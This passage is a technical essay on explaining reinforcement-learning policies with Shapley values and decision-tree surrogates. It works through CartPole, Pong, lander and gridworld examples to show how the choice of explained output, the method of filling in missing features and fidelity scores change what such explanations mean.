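# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with SHAP and decision trees: what fidelity scores show

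## Policies, attributions and surrogate trees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, often with many thousands of parameters, and nobody can work out the rule by reading them. Researchers therefore explain these networks indirectly, commonly by one of two methods. The first uses Shapley values to divide credit for an action among the network's inputs. These values come from a 1953 proposal in game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the family of methods that estimate them for trained models. The second method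 trains a simpler model, usually a decision tree, to copy the network's choices.

Suppose an engineer has a trained network, a chart of its SHAP values, and a decision tree that chooses the same action as the network in 99% of states, and a colleague asks why the network acts as it does. A truthful answer depends on what the SHAP values, the tree and the agreement score each measure, and over which states. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) assembled such a set for networks that play two Atari games and land a simulated spacecraft. They computed SHAP values for the inputs, fitted trees to the networks' own actions, and measured how often each tree agreed with its network.

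### The basic terms, on one control task

CartPole is a small standard task in which an agent pushes a cart along a track to balance a pole hinged to the cart. At each step the agent observes a state made up of four numbers, called features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing left or right with a fixed force. One run of the task from start to finish is called an episode. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the reference page for the widely used Gymnasium version, an episode begins with all four features at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans by more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Every step earns a reward of 1.

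The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write the return from step *t* as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where *R* is the reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a full CartPole episode of 500 steps has a discounted return of about 99.3, and an episode that fails after 200 steps has one of about 86.6. Published CartPole scores are usually plain sums, so that 500 is a perfect score.

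A value function gives the expected return if the agent starts in a given state and follows its policy, or if it first takes a given action in that state and then follows its policy. Some networks, such as the Deep Q-Network (DQN), output an estimated value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Others output a probability for each action. An explanation of a network's output can therefore be about estimated returns or action probabilities, depending on the network. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), the outcomes of that behaviour (the return it actually collects) and its predictions (its estimates of return), and they find that earlier work often left unclear which of these it was explaining.

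A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. *CDT* (2020), a paper on decision-tree policies, includes a deterministic policy for CartPole that pushes right if three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is above zero, and left otherwise. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, such as 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities.

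Knowing that a policy performs well is not enough to predict its action in a particular state, because two good policies for the same task can choose different actions. *BASIL* (2025) gives another rule for CartPole, found by evolutionary search, that earned the full 500 in test episodes. It pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. When the pole leans slightly right, with an angle of 0.01, and is turning left, with an angular velocity of −0.04, the sum in the one-line rule from *CDT* is 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01, so that rule pushes left. The *BASIL* rule pushes right because both of its conditions hold. An episode can begin in this state, so the two policies may choose different actions at the first step.

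A policy's visited states are the states an agent meets when it acts by that policy, in the proportions in which it meets them. CartPole's observation space includes cart positions up to 4.8 units from the center and pole angles up to about 24 degrees, but an episode ends when either passes half its limit. A competent policy keeps to a much smaller region, with the pole close to upright. A figure such as "99% of states" means little unless its author says which policy's visited states it covers. The network and the tree may well visit different states, because a single different push leads to a different next state, and the difference can grow from there.

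### What a reader of the chart and the tree sees

For one state and one output, a SHAP explanation is a list of numbers, one for each feature. Each number estimates the feature's Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which the features can be revealed. The sign gives the direction of that contribution. In an example from Li, Siddique and Cao's *From Explainability to Interpretability* (2025), two actions are coded −1 and +1. A positive value means that the feature pushes the output towards the action coded +1, and a negative value means that it pushes the output towards the action coded −1.

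Analysts can combine many such lists in one chart. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes computing the values for every state of an episode, or of a set of episodes. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) contains a typical chart, for a network that steers a simulated bicycle. It has one dot for each observation and orders the features by their mean absolute SHAP value. Because the order depends on an average, it doesn't show whether a feature has a large effect in only some observations. For example, the speed at which the bicycle tips sideways is close to zero in most of the observations and hardly affects the steering there, but in some observations its effect is comparatively large. Those may be the moments an engineer cares about most.

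A decision tree is a set of nested tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold and sends the state to the left or the right, and each leaf holds an action. For the simulated spacecraft, whose eight features include position, velocity and tilt, Qian and colleagues trace a state with a vertical velocity of −0.580 and an angular velocity of −0.050 through one of their trees:

1. The vertical velocity is at most −0.05, so the state goes left.
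2. The angular velocity is at most 0.02, so it goes left again.
3. The vertical velocity is at most −0.1, so it goes left a third time and reaches a leaf: fire the main engine.

Anyone can follow this, and it makes sense as piloting, since the craft is falling and the engine slows it. But it is easy to follow largely because the features mean something to people. For the Atari games, the same kind of trees test sixteen numbers that an image-processing network extracts from the screen. A node such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" is just as simple to apply but means nothing to a player. Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to a depth of three to fit the page, while the agreement scores and returns they report are for the full trees, not the printed ones.

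Even a very small tree loses detail when a person puts it into words. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, print a CartPole tree with four leaves and paraphrase it path by path. The cart moves left if the pole leans left and is turning left, right if it leans right and is turning right, and towards the lean if the pole leans one way and turns the other. These rules reduce to "move towards the lean", which would need only one test. Vos and Verwer remark that the two halves of the tree are almost equal, so anything the extra tests add must come from small differences in thresholds, which the paraphrase omits. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) are far larger, with about 1,800 leaves each at a depth of 15. A machine can check trees of this size,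 but they are too large for a person to understand as a whole.

### Three questions about one network

"Why does the network do that?" runs together at least three questions, and evidence on one of them can be worthless for another.

One question is what the network will do in a given state. A tree that agrees with the network in nearly all of a stated set of states is good evidence for predicting this in similar states. The tree's predictions may rest on anything correlated with the network's choice.

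Another question is which inputs the action depends on, meaning whether the network would act differently if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. The inputs that predict an action well may not be the ones it depends on, as the Atari game Pong shows. The agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents in which a decision tree over named objects makes the final choice. They found that the Pong tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%, and an agent can play well using either. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and reran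 their agents without retraining. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the tree-based agents and ordinary deep networks.

Before the opponent's paddle was removed, the ordinary networks' importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence a network's output, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player. A screen with a missing paddle is unfamiliar to the networks, so the collapse alone does not show what information they took from the opponent's position. It does show that they needed to see the opponent, which a good Pong player does not need to do.

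Knowing exactly which inputs matter still doesn't show how the network computes its action from layer to layer. To apply the one-line CartPole rule, one network might compute the weighted sum of angle and angular velocity in a single unit, while another might divide the angle into narrow bands and store a cut-off velocity for each. If both networks push the cart the same way in every state, a researcher can't distinguish them from records of states and actions, and has to examine or alter the activations inside. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that importance maps help to locate the decisive regions of the input but don't explain the reasoning.

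A tree fitted to recorded behaviour is built without examining the network's internals. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) explain agents using only their states, actions and rewards. They concede that this kind of analysis is inherently limited, but defend it as useful for validating performance and workable where nobody understands the mechanism or has access to it. That seems a fair account of what such a tree is good for, provided its users claim no more. In *ReShap*, a language model turns a path through the tree into prose, and one result does claim more. It begins, "The agent executed Action 7 because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold". That threshold is part of the tree, and the path cannot show whether feature 13 had any part in the network's choice.

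### Explaining a network and replacing it

People also build trees for two purposes. Some want to explain a network that will go on acting, so they use the tree as evidence about the network. Others want to replace the network with the tree, so the tree's own performance is what matters.

Li and colleagues argue for replacing the network with a readable policy where the stakes are high, because such a policy lets a user reproduce and predict what an agent will do, while Shapley values for single states do not. They used the Shapley values of three CartPole networks to derive a linear rule for each, and the rules scored 500 in testing. Vos and Verwer train a tree directly on the task's rewards instead of copying a network, so the tree cannot misrepresent how a network makes decisions. Their CartPole trees, with at most 16 leaves, averaged 493.75, against 492.62 for a network trained by a standard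 method.

A tree can successfully replace a network and still describe it poorly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a pole-balancing network into a tree of depth seven, in a version of the task where the push can take any strength within a range. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, matching the network's return. But the network applies finely graded forces and holds the pole nearly still, while the tree jumps between a few fixed forces, rapidly reversing direction, and the pole rocks from side to side. Although this was a master's seminar project on a toy problem, one case is enough to show that equal returns do not imply equal behaviour. An engineer who wanted a readable controller might accept the tree after considering wear on the motor, but one who used it to explain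 how the network balances the pole would wrongly describe the network's control as jerky.

### A two-feature example

A stripped-down version of Pong makes these distinctions small enough to work through by hand. Each state has two yes/no features:

- B is yes when the ball is above the agent's own paddle.
- E is yes when the opponent's paddle is above the agent's own paddle.

The network is deterministic and moves up exactly when E is yes. It ignores B. In the visited states each feature is yes half the time, and the two features agree in 99% of those states, which fixes the probability of every combination:

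| B | E | Share of visited states | The network's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.495 | up |
| no | no | 0.495 | not up |
| yes | no | 0.005 | not up |
| no | yes | 0.005 | up |

The example is based on the Pong agents of Delfosse and colleagues, but its numbers don't come from their work. They report a correlation above 99% between two heights on the screen, while the 99% here is the share of visited states in which two yes/no features have the same value.

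## Choosing which output the Shapley values explain

To divide credit between B and E in this example, we first have to choose what the credit is for. It could be for the upward move, the points the agent goes on to win, or the network's estimate of those points. Shapley's formula works for any of these, but a feature can matter a lot to one and not at all to another.

### The formula and its axioms

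The formula comes from games in which players form coalitions. A characteristic function *v* gives the payoff *v*(*C*) that each coalition *C* can obtain by itself. If *F* is the set of all players and |*C*| is the number of players in *C*, the Shapley value of player *i* is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of *i*, meaning what coalition *C* gains when *i* joins. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*. The sum is therefore the average marginal contribution of *i* over all orderings.

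Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats, in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. A coalition is worth 1 if it can win a simple majority vote and 0 if it can't. No party can win alone, but any two can. Whichever of the six possible orders the parties join in, the second turns a losing coalition into a winning one and gets all the credit. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The formula gives the same result for party C, because joining A alone or B alone adds 1 with a weight of 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3, and joining nobody or both of the others adds nothing.

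Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to *v*(*F*) − *v*(∅), the difference between the payoff with everyone and the payoff with no one.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition have equal values.
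- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.

Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues remark that it does. Splitting the payoff equally among all players satisfies those three and still gives a share to a player who adds nothing. People rely on nullity when they read a zero as "this feature contributed nothing". But whether a feature adds anything depends entirely on *v*, which the axioms don't specify.

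### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

To explain a network, an analyst treats the features of a state as the players and lets *v*(*C*) be the network's output when only the features in *C* are known. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) introduced a framework for this, called SVERL, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Their longer 2025 paper develops it into separate explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions, each with its own characteristic function. In the formulas below, π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in state *s*. The weight *p*(*s′* | *s_C*) is the share of state *s′* among the visited states that match *s* on the known features. Averaging over matching states is one of several ways to fill in the unknown features.

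Behaviour explanations use the average probability of an action over the matching states:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

They answer the question "how much did each feature raise or lower the chance of this action?"

Outcome explanations use an expected return:

$$\tilde v_s(C)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[G_t\mid S_t=s\right].$$

Here μ is an altered policy. In state *s*, the agent draws its action from the averaged probabilities in the previous formula, and in every other state it follows the network. The Shapley values then measure how much the agent gains or loses from having access to each feature in *s*.

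Prediction explanations use the average of an estimate *v̂*, which may come from the network or from an observer:

$$\hat v_s(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v(s').$$

They answer the question "how much did each feature raise or lower the estimate?"

Beechey and colleagues compare the three on a vehicle that follows road signs through two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, turning left would lead to an equally short route. At the second, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the episode. The Shapley values of the sign's direction are:

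| What the values explain | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return obtained | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The distance and the direction have the same Shapley values throughout, because either one identifies the junction. With neither known, the vehicle makes the correct turn half the time. With either known, it always does, and the two features split the gain of 0.5 equally. At the second junction, guessing has an expected return of 4, the mean of 9 and −1, while reading the sign has a return of 9, so the features share a gain of 5. At the first junction, both turns lead to a return of 8, so there is no gain to share. For predictions, the starting point is the average estimate, 8.5. The estimate is lower at the first junction, at 8, and higher at the second, at 9.

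So at the first junction, the sign determines the turn, doesn't affect the return, and lowers the estimate because it shows that the destination is still far away. All three explanations are correct, and a chart labelled only "SHAP values" could contain any of them.

An outcome value can also be negative, which means that the agent would do better without the feature. In another of their examples, an agent starts in one of the two bottom squares of a small grid. It should go East from square 1 and North from every other square it visits. From square 2, beside square 1, going North leads to a return of 7, while trying to go East wastes a step. An agent in square 2 that knows neither coordinate goes North with probability 6/7, for an expected return of 6.83. If it learns only its *y*-coordinate, it knows it is in the bottom row, where East is the right move from square 1. The probability of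 North then falls to 2/3 and the expected return to 6.5. The Shapley value of *y* is therefore about −0.17, and that of *x*, which is enough to determine the right move, is about +0.33.

Behaviour and outcome explanations can differ on the relative importance of two features. Beechey and colleagues found a square in a third grid where *x* contributes more than *y* to the probability of the best action but exactly as much to the return. Learning *x* also makes the worst action more likely in that square, which an explanation of the best action's probability doesn't show.

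Outcome explanations come closest to what people mean when they ask whether a feature matters to an agent, but they require the most computation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that estimating them separately for every state and every subset of features means solving 2^|*F*| problems per state, where |*F*| is the number of features. For a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, that is more than 11 billion problems.

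### Credit for a feature that changes nothing

Analysts often apply SHAP to whatever a network outputs. A DQN outputs estimated returns, so the Shapley values explain its predictions, even if the analyst wanted to explain something else. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that such explanations can be misleading when read as accounts of behaviour or performance.

Their example is a grid with two columns. An agent starts in either bottom square, and each column has a goal at the top, two steps from the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal gives +10. Going North is best everywhere, with a return of 8 from the two bottom squares (states 1 and 2) and 9 from the two middle squares (states 3 and 4). The features are the coordinates *x* and *y*, but an agent that always goes North needs neither.

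The Shapley values for the estimated return of going North in state 1 follow from four numbers:

1. With neither coordinate known, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the four states, and the average estimate is 8.5.
2. With only *y* known, it must be in the bottom row, and the estimate is 8.
3. With only *x* known, it is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 3, and the estimate is 8.5.
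4. With both known, the estimate is 8.

Learning *y* lowers the estimate by 0.5 whether or not *x* is already known, so *y* has a Shapley value of −0.5 and *x* has a Shapley value of 0. But hiding *y* from the agent would change neither its action nor its return. Both coordinates have a Shapley value of 0 for behaviour and for outcomes.

The −0.5 is correct as an explanation of a prediction. Every estimate in the calculation assumes that the agent still sees every feature and acts as usual, so hiding a feature changes only what an observer can infer about the distance to the goal, not what the agent does.

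Prediction explanations can also wrongly suggest that an agent ignores features it is reacting to. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the expected return is zero in every state of the game. A prediction explanation therefore gives all nine squares a Shapley value of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. In that state, outcome explanations give the most credit to the opponent's two squares.

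### Averages of action numbers

Explaining behaviour avoids these errors but brings in a problem of its own when the actions are discrete. For a deterministic policy, some analysts use the chosen action itself as the output. With some features missing, the characteristic function is then the average action over the matching states:

$$v(C)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s').$$

This makes sense for a steering angle, since the average of two angles is another angle. SVERL includes a version for continuous actions that explains the average action. But the number of a discrete action is only a label. If a network chooses action 2 in half of the matching states and action 8 in the other half, the formula gives 5, and action 5 may be unrelated to both. Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that the formula is invalid for discrete actions because adding them is meaningless.

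The formula causes no problem when there are only two actions. Li and colleagues use it in SILVER, their method for turning Shapley values into readable rules, with the actions coded −1 and +1. If *P* is the probability of the action coded +1, the average is 2*P* − 1, so by linearity each Shapley value is twice what it would be for *P*. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) extends the method to the nine actions of the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. It replaces a labelling step that worked only for two actions, but keeps the averaging formula for deterministic policies. *ReShap*, by Qian and colleagues, also gives this formula, alongside one for action probabilities.

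Averaging action numbers can give a misleading result, as it does for the simulated spacecraft in *ReShap*. The spacecraft's actions are 0 (do nothing), 1 (fire the left engine), 2 (fire the main engine) and 3 (fire the right engine), so averaging left and right gives the main engine. For one state, a formula that Qian and colleagues fitted to a network's choices gives the four actions probabilities of 0.03, 0.38, 0.28 and 0.31. The average action number is about 1.9, which rounds to 2, the main engine, even though the main engine is the least likely of the three engines to be fired.

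The Shapley values inherit the problem. Suppose a simplified lander has two yes/no features, "falling fast" and "leaning left", which are independent and each true half the time. The network fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling fast. Otherwise it fires the left engine if the craft leans left, and the right engine if it doesn't. In a state where both features are true, the network fires the main engine, and the lean has no bearing on that. The Shapley values depend on the output that the analyst explains:

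| Output explained | Falling fast | Leaning left |
|---|---|---|
| Action number (left 1, main 2, right 3) | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Action number (left 1, right 2, main 3) | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Probability of firing the main engine | +0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the two features look equally influential. Swapping two labels changes how influential they appear, even though the network is the same. Only the Shapley values for the probability attribute everything to the fall. When discussing linear regression as a surrogate, Qian and colleagues call it "ill-posed" to predict action numbers with a single continuous output. The same objection applies to a characteristic function that averages those numbers.

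### Probability, logit or gap to the runner-up

The probability of the chosen action is the most natural replacement. It doesn't depend on how the actions are numbered, and its Shapley values are in units readers can understand. It also works for a deterministic network, for which the probability is 1 in states where the network takes the action and 0 elsewhere.

But Shapley values for the probability of one action can hide how a feature affects the other actions. Beechey and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks around four squares, each with a number and a colour. Squares 3 and 4 are both green. The agent goes North from square 3 and West from square 4. At square 3, the Shapley values for the probability of North are 0.625 for the number and 0.125 for the colour. The colour also has a value of 0.125 for the probability of West, so it doesn't favour North over West. Seeing green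 rules out the other two squares and makes both actions more likely.

Probabilities also level off near 0 and 1. Networks that output probabilities usually compute a raw score, called a logit, for each action and then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With two actions, a lead of 3 in the logits gives the leading action a probability of 0.953, and a lead of 6 gives it 0.998, so a feature that doubles the lead from 3 to 6 barely changes the probability. Logits preserve that difference, which is useful when the network is almost certain everywhere and the analyst wants to know why.

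However, a single logit is a poor guide to which action the agent will choose. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature could have a large Shapley value for the chosen action's logit but no effect on what the agent does. The same problem occurs in the two-column grid, where *y* shifts the estimated return of every sensible move together.

Subtracting a competing action's score removes any shift the two scores share. Because Shapley values are linear, the Shapley values of the gap are the differences between those of the two scores. At square 3, the number's Shapley value for the gap between the probabilities of North and West is 0.625 − (−0.375) = 1, and the colour's is 0.125 − 0.125 = 0. This is the right answer to "why North and not West?", since green doesn't distinguish between the two actions.

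Explaining the gap also fixes the problem with the two-column grid when the analyst compares North with East. Going East wastes one step, so it is always worth exactly 1 less than going North. Because the gap is the same in all four states, both coordinates have a Shapley value of zero. Comparing North with South in state 1 gives *y* a value of −0.5 again, because that gap depends on the row. Going South is worth 1 less than going North in the bottom row, where the agent bumps into the edge, but 2 less in the middle row, where it has to climb back up. East and South are tied as runner-up in state 1, so "the gap to the runner-up" is ambiguous there. The analyst has to name the competing action and keep it fixed while features are missing.

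The probability of the chosen action seems the best default for explaining what the network does. The gap between two actions is better for explaining why the network ranked one above the other, provided that the explanation names both. With nine actions there are 36 pairs, which is too many for most readers to want to look through.

### From single states to a global chart

Each of these values applies to one state. For behaviour and predictions, averaging a feature's values over the visited states always gives exactly zero, so the average is no use as a summary. Beechey and colleagues prove this for the probability of any fixed action. Whichever features are known, the characteristic function's average over the visited states is the action's overall probability. Every marginal contribution therefore averages to zero, and so does every Shapley value. For example, the sign's direction has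 a value of +0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 for turning right at the second.

If the analyst instead explains whichever action the network chose in each state, the direction has a Shapley value of +0.25 at both junctions, so its average is also +0.25. A global chart therefore needs a label specifying whether its values explain the same action in every state or the action chosen in each one.

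Outcome values do not have to cancel. Beechey and colleagues (2023) also describe a global version that hides features in every state, not just one, and measures how much return the agent loses. In one small grid, the values are 1.43 for *x* and 0.64 for *y*. This version suits an engineer deciding which sensors to improve, because it measures what the agent would lose without them.

Most charts avoid the cancellation by averaging absolute values. In Qian and colleagues' charts, vertical velocity ranks first for all three networks that land the spacecraft. Bar height also depends on how much the output varies. One of their Ms. Pac-Man networks chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and its bars are close to zero because its output barely varied.

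Absolute values also discard the direction of each effect, so two very different networks can have the same chart. Suppose a network has two independent yes/no features, each yes half the time. One network moves up with probability 1 if both are yes, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is. Another moves up exactly when the two features are equal. For the probability of moving up, both features have Shapley values of +0.25 or −0.25 in every state of both networks, so every bar in both charts is 0.25 high. In the first network, a yes always makes moving up more likely, whereas in the second it has a value of +0.25 when the other feature is also yes and −0.25 when it is no. A chart with one dot per state, coloured by the feature's value, would show this difference.

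## Filling in missing features and estimating the values

Once the analyst has chosen an output, the characteristic function still needs a value for every coalition of known features. A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill them in. The two common ways of doing this can give different Shapley values for the same network, state and output.

### Marginal and conditional values

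Let *f* be the output, *x_C* the values of the known features in the state to be explained, and *X_R* the remaining features, treated as random. Marginal Shapley values use the characteristic function

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_C,X_R)\right].$$

To compute it, the analyst keeps the known features, copies the remaining ones from a randomly chosen visited state, runs the network on the combination, and averages over many such states. Conditional Shapley values use

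$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_C,X_R)\mid X_C=x_C\right],$$

which averages only over visited states that match the known features, as Beechey and colleagues did in the grid and road-sign examples. If the features are independent, the two versions are equal.

In the two-feature example they are far apart. The network moves up exactly when E is yes, and B and E agree in 99% of visited states. Take the state in which both are yes, and explain the probability of moving up:

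| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| E only | 1 | 1 |
| B and E | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for B differs. The marginal average uses the values of E from all visited states, where E is yes half the time. The conditional average uses only the states where B is yes. B is yes in 0.5 of all visited states, and B and E are both yes in 0.495, so the conditional average is 0.495/0.5 = 0.99.

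With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them, and each Shapley value is the mean of two contributions:

- Marginal value of B: revealing B first adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and revealing it second adds 1 − 1 = 0. The mean is 0.
- Marginal value of E: revealing E first adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and revealing it second adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The mean is 0.5.
- Conditional value of B: revealing B first adds 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, and revealing it second adds 1 − 1 = 0. The mean is 0.245.
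- Conditional value of E: revealing E first adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and revealing it second adds 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The mean is 0.255.

Each pair adds up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. The marginal values show that the network's output responds to E and not to B, while the conditional values show that B and E are almost equally informative about what the network will do. Changing B alone never alters the network's action, so B's conditional value of 0.245 does not mean that the network uses B.

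Both versions also depend on the states the analyst draws from. If E were yes in 90% of them, the starting average would be 0.9 and the marginal value of E would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the network hadn't changed.

### The dispute over impossible states

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for using marginal values. In their version of the two-feature example, the features always agree, and the conditional calculation assigns 0.25 to the feature the model doesn't use. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number that a program receives as input. An input's contribution is the effect of setting that number by hand, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. The expected output after such a change is the marginal average. This holds whatever the causal relationships in the outside world, because it assumes only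 that a program's inputs cause its output.

Janzing and colleagues point out that the conditional value of B doesn't break the nullity axiom, under which a player that adds nothing gets nothing. The axiom applies to the characteristic function, and knowing B changes the conditional characteristic function from 0.5 to 0.99.

Janzing and colleagues also ran a numerical comparison on linear models, in which marginal estimates came closer to the true contribution of each feature. They define the true contribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the conditional version could not have done better. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than their argument.

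The objection to marginal values is that they require the network's output in states that can't occur. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains that splicing data points together produces highly unrealistic inputs, and gives the example of a handwritten digit whose missing pixels come from other digits. In the two-feature example, the marginal average for B gives half its weight to the state with B yes and E no, which accounts for 0.5% of visited states. For the simulated spacecraft, a splice could combine a mid-air altitude with leg-sensor readings from a craft that has landed. Training never corrected the network's output for such a state, so the average includes an output that could be almost anything.

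A second network shows what is at stake. Suppose it moves up only when B and E are both yes. It differs from the original network only when B is no and E is yes, which is 0.5% of visited states. In the state where both are yes, the two networks have these Shapley values:

| Network | Marginal values (B, E) | Conditional values (B, E) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up when E is yes | 0, 0.5 | 0.245, 0.255 |
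| Moves up when both are yes | 0.2525, 0.2525 | 0.2525, 0.2525 |

The networks differ clearly in their marginal values but barely in their conditional values. An engineer worried that the positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball might diverge will want the marginal values. However, if the two features always matched, the networks would act identically in every visited state, and their marginal values would still differ solely because of states that never occur.

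Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the use. They call these values "interventional" and "observational" respectively, and both pairs of names are common. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, using four features but not body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because it correlates with features that the model uses. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could therefore help reveal when a model relies on a sensitive attribute through stand-ins.

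They then tried both marginal and conditional values on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal values. In the second task, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and tried to identify those 40. They found more of them using conditional values. The fitted model had kept only some genes from each correlated group, and the other genes in the group also received credit under conditional values.

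Explaining why a network acts as it does is closer to the loan case, because the network itself is the object of study. Chen and colleagues say the same of most uses of explainable AI. Marginal values therefore seem the better default for finding which inputs an action depends on, provided the analyst checks how many of the spliced states the agent could ever meet. Conditional values suit an observer who sees only some features and wants to predict the action.

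### When one feature changes another

Some features physically affect others, and neither version accounts for the direction of these effects. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) studied a network that controls a robot arm to move a lever to a target angle. Its eight inputs are three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Turning a joint changes the distances, so a joint angle can affect the output both directly, as an input, and indirectly, through the distances.

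Marginal values count only the direct effect. Causal Shapley values count both, by replacing the conditional average with the expected output after someone physically sets the known features:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_C=x_C)\right].$$

The remaining features downstream of the known ones then change in response, while those upstream keep their usual distribution. The analyst has to specify the causal order. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

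Remman and colleagues compared marginal and causal SHAP values at three moments on the real robot. The marginal method mostly gave more credit to the distances, while the causal method mostly gave more to the joint angles. As the arm pulled the lever, the two distances received more than half of the total marginal credit for three of the network's four outputs. During grasping, the causal method ranked the lever's current angle lowest of all the features. The researchers find this curious, since the arm's movement should depend on where the lever is, and they suspect that the method moved the angle's credit to features earlier in the causal order. The software also forced them to make causal assumptions they didn't believe. They had to give the target angle a place in the order, although it is causally unconnected to the other features, and to let the joint angles influence the gripper opening.

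Remman and colleagues favour causal values partly because these agree better with human intuition. But a network may not work as people expect, so this agreement is weak evidence about the network. Marginal and causal values also model different changes. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if a joint sensor sent a wrong reading needs marginal values, which leave the other inputs as they are. Causal values are needed to learn what would happen if the arm itself were bent differently, because the distances would change too.

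### What the values can't tell about nearby states

The marginal value of B was 0 because B contributed nothing in either order. A zero can also come from contributions that cancel. Suppose B and E are independent and each is yes half the time. Another network moves up with probability 0.6 if both are yes, 0.1 if only B is, 0.4 if only E is, and 0.7 if neither is. In the state where both are yes, revealing B first lowers the average probability of moving up from 0.45 to 0.35, and revealing B after E raises it from 0.5 to 0.6. The Shapley value of B is therefore 0 under both definitions, even though changing B to no in that state would cut the probability of moving up from 0.6 to 0.4.

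Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- The method is complete: the attributions in a state add up to the output there minus the average output over the background data.
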